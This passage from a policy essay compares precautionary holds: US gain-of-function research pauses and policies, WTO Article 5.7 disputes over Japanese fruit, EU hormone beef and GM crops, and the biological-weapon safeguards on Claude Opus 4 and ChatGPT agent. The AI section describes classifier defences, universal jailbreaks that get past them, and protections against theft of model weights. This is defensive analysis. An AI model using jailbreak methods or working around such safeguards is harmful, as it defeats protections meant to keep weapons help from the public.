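The government was waiting for a risk-benefit assessment and for recommendations from NSABB, with public consultations organized by the National Research Council. The pause had no expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service noted at the time that it would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015.

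### What the risk assessment could not estimate

NIH commissioned the assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, whose 2016 final report ran to about 1,000 pages. Gryphon used quantitative models for accidents, a partly quantitative analysis for theft and misuse, and a qualitative review for benefits. For accidents, it modelled how a virus might infect a worker or otherwise leave the laboratory, spread locally, cause a pandemic, and kill people. It then compared an enhanced strain with the natural strain laboratories already handled.

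Gryphon's main results were relative risks, because it did not think the data could support a reliable absolute risk. Laboratories had too few good records of human error, infections and escapes. This is a serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to fund an experiment. Suppose that an enhanced strain is ten times as likely as the natural one to cause a pandemic. Many people would accept that increase for a useful vaccine if it raised the chance per year of work from one in a billion to one in 100 million, but hardly anybody would if it raised the chance from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

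Scientists who did estimate the absolute risk disagreed enormously. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity researcher, put it between one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years and about one in 1,000. They multiplied the rate of past infections in high-containment laboratories, about two per 1,000 laboratory-years, by an assumed 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a transmissible flu strain would spread widely. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that the risk was less than one pandemic in 33 billion years, because his laboratory had far better precautions than average, including vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets.

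Fouchier was right that an average accident rate can overstate the risk at an exceptional laboratory. But his figure is hard to believe, because it depends on every safeguard working almost perfectly and independently of the others. A careless manager or an unnoticed design fault can defeat several safeguards at once, and no laboratory has operated long enough to check a figure like his.

The benefits were also hard to measure. When GAO searched for literature from 2019 to 2024 on the outcomes of this research, it found 11 relevant publications, of which seven were commentaries and only two were research articles. It also reviewed policy reports and interviewed eight experts. It found broad agreement that the work could cause accidents or be misused, and that it had taught scientists about how pathogens infect people. There was no broad agreement on how far the research had directly led to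 vaccines or treatments.

### The review framework of 2017

NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016, soon after Gryphon's final report. It advised extra oversight for the small subset of studies that raised concern, not a ban. The White House science office published guidance for such reviews in January 2017, and the health department adopted a framework that December, when NIH lifted the pause. The pause had lasted three years and two months, and the government spent about half of that time turning NSABB's advice into rules.

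Under the framework, a funding agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If so, it sent the proposal to a committee in the health department. The committee asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The definition generally excluded surveillance and vaccine development.

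The committee had handled only three projects by 2021. That could mean very few scientists wanted to do such work, or that NIH was referring too little of it. NIH decided, for example, that the framework did not apply to bat coronavirus research it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The decision became a major controversy after COVID-19 appeared in the same city, although the pandemic's origin remains disputed. In 2023 GAO recommended that the health department standardize the terms it used to identify proposals for review and tell the public more about its reviews. The department had done neither by December 2025.

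The evidence helped narrow the concern. The pause had covered broad types of work on three viruses, and NSABB concluded that only a small subset needed special treatment. But the evidence didn't establish whether that subset was worth the risk, so the framework passed that judgement to a committee, which had to make it for each project without a reliable estimate of the absolute risk.

This was a defensible way to end the hold. Waiting for a good estimate might have meant waiting indefinitely, and a committee can at least reject a badly designed experiment or an unsuitable laboratory. But nobody then took responsibility for producing the missing data. GAO has repeatedly recommended a single federal body to evaluate the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but the government had not created one by the end of 2025.

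### The order of May 2025

In 2024 the government wrote a broader oversight policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that research institutions had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which blames the Biden administration for allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight.

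The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and required it to issue guidance on suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until then. The order did not commission a new risk assessment. The office missed the 2 September 2025 deadline by more than ten months.

In June 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would terminate or suspend funding for affected projects. NIH defined the affected research as work that could cause disease by making any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread (reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety*, 2025). The 2014 pause had covered only three kinds of virus. According to press reports that summer, dozens of projects were suspended, including studies of tuberculosis.

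The same order called for new rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and NIH has left its existing screening requirements in force until the new ones fully apply, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates. The government could have done something similar for gain-of-function research by letting the 2024 policy operate while it wrote a stricter one. Halting the work was safer if the 2024 policy was as weak as the administration believed, but it meant that the science office's delay hurt researchers much more.

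### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and published eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could result:

- making an agent more harmful
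- weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resist useful drugs or evade detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that merely could lead to one of these outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It can receive funding after a new federal review body checks that it doesn't fall under the ban. A paused project can resume if the reviewers clear it and the agency agrees. If the reviewers decide that it meets the definition of dangerous research, the temporary suspension becomes a permanent loss of federal funding.

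The suspension continues after the policy's publication until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The condition for ending it has changed from writing a policy to putting one into operation. The order left room for this change because it suspended the research "at least" until the policy was written.

The timetable is also inconsistent. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance and another gives them 120, which is the figure in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's 120-day deadline was 17 November 2026. As of the day before, 18 months after the order, Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged research as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

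Most paused projects would not restart immediately even if the guidance appeared on time. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees, and they need procedures in place before they can send a potentially dangerous proposal to a funding agency. The federal body then aims to finish each review within 90 days, though urgent work can get a review within 30. An institution that takes until the January deadline and then waits the full 90 days would get a recommendation in mid-April 2027, almost two years after the order.

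The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. That is better than marijuana's Schedule I status, which has no review date. But the policy doesn't specify what evidence would justify removing an outcome from the banned list, and it funds no research to find out.

### Objections from researchers and from advocates of stricter control

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories are too broad and that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research to detect, prevent and treat disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function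 Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns about preparedness from other infectious disease experts.

The complaint about scope is strong. A scientist who wants to know whether a virus could escape a vaccine may need to grow variants that do, which is close to the second outcome on the list. A study of antibiotic resistance may produce resistant bacteria, which is close to the third. The requirement of significant harm to society should exclude much of this work, but applying it takes judgement. It also takes judgement to decide whether a bad outcome is a "substantial risk", which puts a project under the ban, or has only a "non-trivial likelihood", which sends it to review. The policy gives no number for either. It also lets agencies bar a scientist from federal life-science funding for up to five years for failing to recognize and report unexpected dangerous results. Many scientists will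 probably avoid any experiment close to the policy's limits.

The objection about vaccines and surveillance is harder to assess. The policy says it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and it tells reviewers to weigh medical benefits. These provisions may not protect the earlier research that developers rely on to know what a vaccine must do, or the experiments that help surveillance teams decide which mutations to look for. But GAO's finding about vaccines and treatments suggests that researchers have not clearly shown how much would be lost.

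Those who wanted stricter control have mostly welcomed the policy. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, by the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, approves of the ban on experiments like the ferret studies and on creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. He also likes the separate review of borderline work, because no list can anticipate every experiment, though he thinks this part still needs thought and discussion.

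The policy controls only federal money, so a privately funded laboratory can still do the banned experiments. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must report such work every year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" it to have plans for stopping the work. According to the policy, a complete halt would need a new law. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to decide on federal funding for high-risk research. Reviewers would then be more independent of the agencies that fund the work, but they would still have no control over privately funded research.

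## Hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops in the European Union

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that restrict imports of food or plants on incomplete evidence must look for the missing evidence and reconsider the restriction within a reasonable time. This is stricter than the review rule in the American gain-of-function policy. The WTO rule has applied to the European Union (EU) since 1995, and the EU has banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones throughout that period.

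### Article 5.7 and its four conditions

The rule is in the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers measures against contaminated food, pests and disease. Normally a government must base such a measure on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures, subject to four conditions. The WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, listed them in 1999 in a dispute over Japanese fruit imports:

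1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet the first two conditions to adopt a measure and the other two to keep it. If it fails any of them, Article 5.7 no longer protects the measure.

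Under Article 5.7, evidence is "insufficient" only if it doesn't allow an adequate risk assessment. Disagreement among scientists doesn't make it insufficient, because a government can base an ordinary measure on the view of a respected minority. There must also be some evidence of a risk, so a government can't use Article 5.7 just because nobody has studied a product.

The WTO cannot repeal a country's laws. If a government loses a case and keeps its measure, the WTO can let the complaining country raise tariffs on goods from the losing country.

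### How long was too long for Japan

Japan banned apples, cherries, walnuts and several other products from countries with codling moth, a pest that Japan did not have. An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by showing that a treatment, usually fumigation and cold storage, killed the moth. It then had to repeat the tests for every other variety of that product. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, explains the American complaint that there was no reason to expect a treatment that had worked on one variety of apple to fail on another.

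Japan argued that its testing rule was at least a valid provisional measure. The Appellate Body disagreed, because Japan had neither looked for the right information nor reviewed the rule in time.

Japan had collected some data, but none of it addressed whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. A government's research doesn't have to produce any particular result, but it has to address the risk the measure is meant to control. The marijuana studies that Roger Egeberg was waiting for in 1970, which concerned dependence rather than medical use, would probably not have met a similar requirement.

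The United States said that Japan's measure was 48 years old. Japan set out the variety-by-variety tests in guidelines in 1987, according to *食品安全・動植物検疫措置に関するWTO紛争事例*, a Japanese series on trade disputes. But the duty to review began only when the agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, so the Appellate Body was judging a delay of about four years. The EU, a third party in the case, argued that four years was not unreasonable.

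The WTO judges set no general time limit. They said that a reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the missing information is to obtain. In this case it was relatively easy to obtain, so they found four years too long. Japan dropped the requirement at the end of 1999.

### The hormone ban, 1981 to 2003

Some farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The dispute concerned six hormones: the natural oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone, and the synthetic trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA).

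The EU at first banned only MGA and let national governments permit the other five hormones for growth promotion. The WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) describes a 1981 directive that allowed this until a "detailed examination" of the hormones' effects. A scientific working group reported in 1982 that the three natural hormones were safe if farmers used them properly, but the European Commission suspended the group before it had finished assessing the synthetic ones. The EU banned all five for growth promotion in 1985. Its Court of Justice annulled that directive on procedural grounds in February 1988, and national governments adopted an essentially identical one two weeks later.

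The United States and Canada, where farmers use the hormones legally, challenged the ban at the WTO. The EU defended it as an ordinary measure, which required a risk assessment. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the EU did not have an adequate one. The EU's studies showed that the hormones posed a general risk of cancer, but they did not examine the risk from residues in the meat of treated cattle.

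The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs. The Commission had meanwhile started a new risk assessment and funded 17 studies covering all six hormones, according to the preamble to the later directive (reproduced by EU Monitor). In 1999 the EU's scientific committee on veterinary measures concluded that oestradiol should be considered a carcinogen (summarized in FoodNavigator's *EU compliance on hormones*, 2003). It said that current knowledge did not allow it to quantify the risk from the other five. The committee reviewed new evidence in 2000 and 2002 and did not change its conclusions.

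In a directive, the European Union (2003) repeated the committee's finding on the five hormones. It kept the ban on oestradiol permanent and made the ban on the others provisional, according to a European Parliament summary. The provisional ban was to apply while the EU sought more information (EU Monitor). The Commission also promised to take new scientific evidence into account (Times Higher Education, *EU bans growth promoting hormones*).

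The provisional ban covered the same meat as the old one, but the EU now had to justify it differently for five of the hormones. It no longer needed a risk assessment for these, and instead had to explain why the evidence was too poor to produce one. The United States pointed out that in the first dispute the EU had argued that the evidence on these hormones was good enough for a risk assessment.

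### When settled evidence becomes insufficient

The EU then argued at the WTO that its new directive complied with the 1998 ruling, so the tariffs had to end. A panel, which rules first in WTO disputes, rejected the EU's scientific case in March 2008. It reasoned that the evidence must have been sufficient to assess all six hormones, because JECFA, an international expert committee, had already done so. The panel would accept that the evidence had since become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new findings called the fundamentals of earlier knowledge into question.

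The WTO appeal ruling *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008) reversed the panel. The Appellate Body agreed that evidence can become insufficient again, but it thought the panel's test would require something close to a scientific revolution. It required only that new evidence from a qualified and respected source cast doubt on whether the existing evidence still allowed a sufficiently objective assessment. JECFA's assessments were relevant but not decisive. Lang had already criticized the panel's test for similar reasons.

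The dispute over children's hormone levels shows the difference between the two tests. A study published in 1994 used a method 100 times as sensitive as the usual one and found much less oestradiol in children before puberty than earlier measurements. If a child's body produces less of the hormone, the same residue in a hamburger adds proportionally more. Sippell, one of the panel's scientific advisers, thought this left the existing data insufficient. Boobis, another adviser, replied that nobody had adequately validated the method, and that later studies found levels higher than in the 1994 study but lower than scientists had once believed.

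The panel had dismissed the study partly because it measured only oestradiol, while the provisional ban covered the other five hormones. That objection was reasonable, but the Appellate Body thought the panel should have looked further, because the EU's scientists had cited uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels when they declined to set a safe intake for any of the six hormones.

The judges also limited how long a government can rely on gaps in the evidence, calling insufficiency a "transitory" state. A government should be able to say what evidence is missing and how it will try to get it. It can't claim that evidence is insufficient just because more research is possible, since that is always true.

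The rulings were less clear about how cautious a government may be. The EU wanted no risk from the additional residues. The panel thought this irrelevant to whether the evidence was sufficient, but the Appellate Body said that a more cautious government may need research that others do not. This is reasonable, because a government that fears greater harm needs a stronger study to reassure it. But if the acceptable risk is zero, no study can be strong enough. Three of the panel's advisers thought the cancer risk from oestradiol residues was too small to calculate, yet the advisers who addressed the point agreed that nobody could guarantee that it was zero. The Appellate Body insisted that the assessment must remain rigorous and objective, but did not explain how a government aiming for zero risk could find the evidence sufficient.

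The World Trade Organization's appeal judges did not decide whether the European Union's ban on hormone-treated beef was lawful. They found that the panel had used the wrong test and had relied on two advisers, Boobis and Boisseau, whose institutional ties compromised its impartiality. The facts were too contested for the judges to settle the question themselves, so they recommended new proceedings.

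### The ban since 2008

The two sides settled the commercial dispute instead. In 2009 the EU agreed to admit a duty-free quota of high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to reduce its tariffs. Canada later made a similar deal. These agreements gave exporters some of the access they wanted but left open whether the evidence on the five hormones was still insufficient.

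The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's food risk assessor, examined newer studies in 2007 and found no reason to revise the earlier opinions. No full reassessment of the five hormones appears to have followed. The European Commission did reopen the hormone law, but for other reasons. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) begins with the rules on products for pets.

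The ban is still in force, according to *Hormones in Meat* by Ireland's food regulator, the FSAI. Its provisional part is now 23 years old, almost six times as long as the period the Appellate Body found unreasonable for Japan. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because it is much easier to find out whether fumigation kills moths in two kinds of apple than whether small residues cause cancer decades later. Even a large population study might not be able to separate the effect of the residues from that of everything else people eat.

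Some of the missing evidence would have been easier to get. Guttenplan, another of the panel's advisers, suggested using newer methods to measure how eating treated beef changes oestrogen levels in the blood of children and post-menopausal women, which he thought could help establish or refute the EU's argument. These measurements would not have answered every question about the five hormones, but they would have tested an assumption behind the EU's refusal to set a safe intake. If the EU has commissioned no comparable work since 2008, it would struggle to show that it is still seeking the information it needs.

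### The halt in approvals of genetically modified crops

The EU's halt on genetically modified crops was informal. Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new crops, although companies kept applying and its law still provided for approvals. National governments voted on each application, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing these products. The Commission could have approved applications when governments deadlocked, but it did not.

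The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003 about the EU's handling of genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium in practice, and had therefore broken its duty to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It did not decide whether the crops were safe.

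The EU replied that the science was developing and that its existing rules were inadequate. The panel accepted neither as a reason to leave applications undecided. If the evidence on a crop was worrying, the EU could refuse it or approve it with conditions. If the evidence was insufficient, the EU could adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7, but it would then have to do research and review the measure, duties it had avoided by making no decision.

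Six member states had also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. They tried to rely on Article 5.7, but the EU's own scientific committees had assessed those crops, and the panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient. Lang is concerned that this implies at least a presumption against using Article 5.7 once a risk assessment has been completed. An assessment may be poor, or may have missed a risk that is discovered later.

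The halt had ended before the panel ruled. New laws on labelling and traceability took full effect in April 2004, and in May the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn after national governments failed to agree. The complaint may have sped up the end of the halt, but the governments had set labelling and traceability as their condition for ending it in 1999. The EU could meet that condition by passing laws, regardless of what researchers found about the crops' safety.

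The end of the halt also affected farmers less than it did importers. The EU has since approved many genetically modified crops for food and animal feed, but European farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize. In 2015 the EU let governments prohibit cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them did. Because these bans don't depend on safety claims, new safety studies give governments no particular reason to lift them.

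### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms. It exempted older methods of causing mutations, such as radiation, because they had a long safety record, which gene editing was too new to have.

In this case the evidence contributed to a change. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority found that the simpler kinds of gene editing posed no new hazards compared with conventional breeding. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments reached a deal. Under the deal, plants that conventional breeding could also have produced are exempt from most of the rules, and only their seeds need labels. Plants with more complex changes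 stay under the existing law, as do those edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides.

The Parliament's environment committee backed the deal in January 2026, but both institutions still had to adopt it formally. The new rules apply two years after they enter into force, so gene-edited plants remain under the old ones until 2028 at the earliest, about ten years after the court's ruling. Plant breeders and many scientists had pressed for the change, which no trade tribunal had ordered, and the Commission wanted crops that could cope better with drought and disease.

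### Does the duty produce reviews?

Article 5.7 has led to at least some review of restrictions. Japan dropped its testing rule within a year of losing its case. After the 1998 ruling, the EU funded 17 studies, and its scientific committee reviewed the hormones three times in four years. It is hard to say how much of the EU's work was due to Article 5.7, since the EU had lost under the ordinary rule requiring a risk assessment and the tariffs gave it another reason to act. The reviews appear to have stopped when the beef deal removed most of that pressure, although the legal duty to review had not changed.

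Enforcing the duty depends on another government being willing to sue. Exporters and their governments care about market access, so they may accept a quota and leave the science unresolved. Consumers who would like cheaper beef, or a better answer about its safety, can't bring a WTO case. Litigation has also become less reliable since December 2019, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

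Lang objects to the penalty for neglecting the research, not to the duty to do it. Under the Appellate Body's reading, a government that has good grounds for a provisional measure but neglects the research loses the protection of Article 5.7 and must justify the measure with a risk assessment. It can't produce one while the evidence is insufficient, so it may have to withdraw a restriction that people need. Lang would let the measure stand and treat the missing research as a separate breach, which the WTO could order the government to correct.

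The United States argued in the Japanese case that such a reading would let provisional measures last indefinitely. Lang replies that a government would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient, and that the WTO could supervise the research more closely. He is right that consumers shouldn't lose protection because an official missed a deadline. But the hormone ban lends some support to the American objection. A government that likes its restriction has little reason to hurry research that might end it, and a separate breach would matter only if somebody acted on it.

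A different objection is that the duty to do research may prolong a hold instead of helping to end it. Research often raises new questions, so if a hold lasts until the uncertainty is gone, each study can extend it. In 2002, for example, the EU's committee reported that the body breaks down the hormones zeranol and trenbolone in more complicated ways than scientists had assumed, and that impurities in commercial MGA needed further study.

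The Appellate Body answered that a government needs enough evidence to assess the risk, but can assess it while some questions are still open. The break-even rule supports this. In the earlier example, break-even was 4.8%. Suppose scientists are confident that the chance of danger is 2%, but new research then leaves them unable to choose between 0.5% and 3.5%. They are less certain than before, but neither figure would justify a hold because both are below break-even. New uncertainty is a reason to keep a hold if it raises the estimated danger above break-even, or if the decision is hard to reverse and a study under way could still raise the estimate above that level.

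## Safeguards against biological misuse: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. It did not know whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and under its own policy that uncertainty was enough to justify the safeguards. OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Unlike the EU with its hormone ban, each company was restricting its own product, and it also chose the tests and judged the results.

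### Capability thresholds and the default rule

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic introduced its thresholds in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments to apply specified safeguards if a model can do specified dangerous things. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

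Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Every model before Opus 4 had ASL-2 safeguards, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 was for models that had reached a threshold called CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines this threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

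The policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore had to justify using weaker safeguards, and the stronger ones applied by default when a model's abilities were unclear.

Anthropic designs most of its tests so that a poor result clearly places a model below the threshold. A model that does well may still be below it, because answering questions about viruses is easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold takes harder tests, usually trials with human participants. Anthropic may therefore be unable to say whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the default determines how the model is treated in the meantime.

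After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also decided to give its next frontier model ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they were needed, and it expected to improve them with practice. So Opus 4 would probably have had them even if its test results had been somewhat more reassuring.

### What Anthropic switched on

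The ASL-3 safeguards have two parts. One makes it harder to misuse the model, and the other makes it harder to steal.

The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. They block a narrow range of harmful information as Claude produces it. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and borderline uses that might be legitimate but were relevant to weapons, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

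Anthropic expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", methods of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences, rather than trying to block every dangerous fact. It paid outsiders to find such methods, monitored conversations for signs of them, and planned to retrain the classifiers when it found one.

The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. It also began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which gives the company more time to notice a theft because the weights are very large files.

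These restrictions were mild compared with Schedule I or the suspension of gain-of-function research, because the model stayed on sale and most people could use it normally. But ASL-3 was the strictest level that Anthropic had worked out in detail, although it did test Opus 4 against the ASL-4 capability threshold and concluded that the model was well below it.

It was hard to know how strong the safeguards needed to be. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic calls the possibility of AI helping people to make such weapons "not yet empirically established" and says that nobody can quantify the risk from real-world statistics. Gryphon Scientific had reached a similar conclusion about the absolute risk from enhanced flu viruses. Anthropic therefore set itself the qualitative standard of putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm.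 It acknowledged that its policy could be read more strictly, but rejected any reading that required burdens out of proportion to the benefits.

Anthropic would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Like Roger Egeberg's letter on marijuana, this plan set no deadline and did not specify what further result would be good enough. But Anthropic did have a written threshold, and it was responsible for the testing.

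### Why the tests could not clear Opus 4

In the most direct test, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used ordinary internet resources, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calls the ratio of these scores "uplift", and here it was 2.53. The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2. The virology scores are the best of five attempts.

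| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a weapon | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern at 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

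Opus 4's uplift was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company decided it was too close to the limit to count as a pass. This was sensible because the groups were so small. The margin on the control group's score was 13 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could easily have been above the limit of 2.8.

The trial was much less suited to showing that a model was dangerous. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4, below Anthropic's threshold of 5. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also unreachable if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75. The result could make Anthropic more or less worried, but it could not have met the company's standard for a significant added risk.

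The other results were mixed. Deloitte's experts thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4 beat the average expert, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged safe enough for ASL-2. The test was therefore little help in showing that Opus 4 was safe.

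Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both long virology tasks, so those tests did not rule it out either. Anthropic made a judgement to clear it because its improvement over Sonnet 3.7 was smaller and the experts were less concerned by it. That judgement is defensible on the evidence as a whole, but "sufficiently far below" evidently had no fixed meaning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the worry was that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice terrorist "like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Kaplan was not certain that the model posed this risk, but the company had not ruled it out.

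### OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the levels are:

- **High:** the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and strong security for its weights.
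- **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must stop developing the model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's High level is close to Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold. One difference is that Anthropic measures a model's help against the tools people had in 2023, while OpenAI uses an earlier year. The same model may therefore give more "meaningful help" by OpenAI's standard, because AI improved considerably in between.

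On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, run programs and take actions for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product with a High rating for biological risk. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the rating was a precaution.

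On many of the tests, ChatGPT agent scored barely higher than earlier OpenAI models. It did no better than they did on questions about fixing virology experiments, although all the models beat the average human expert. It was better than earlier models at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but still worse than the median expert. It improved most clearly on tasks that required finding and combining information from many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave it ten very hard questions of this kind. It answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.

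Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience. It still gave wrong details that could set a partly trained person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. But the experts were concerned about a resourceful, persistent novice.

OpenAI justified the rating on the grounds that its earlier models had already been close to the High level and that a series of small improvements could carry a model past it. This was a good reason for caution, because if a company compares each new model only with the previous one, every step can seem harmless even when the total change is large. Since the reasoning drew on several models, a reassuring test of one ability in ChatGPT agent would not necessarily have been enough to undo the rating.

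### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both companies had mainly tested their models' knowledge and planning. Making a virus also takes practical skill, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, so a person with good written instructions can still fail. After the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg, analysts at the research organization Epoch AI, asked whether the companies' tests measured the real risk from amateurs.

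Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

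The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had safety training, a few hours of practice with language models, and an equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used doesn't cause disease. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

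Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better by other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

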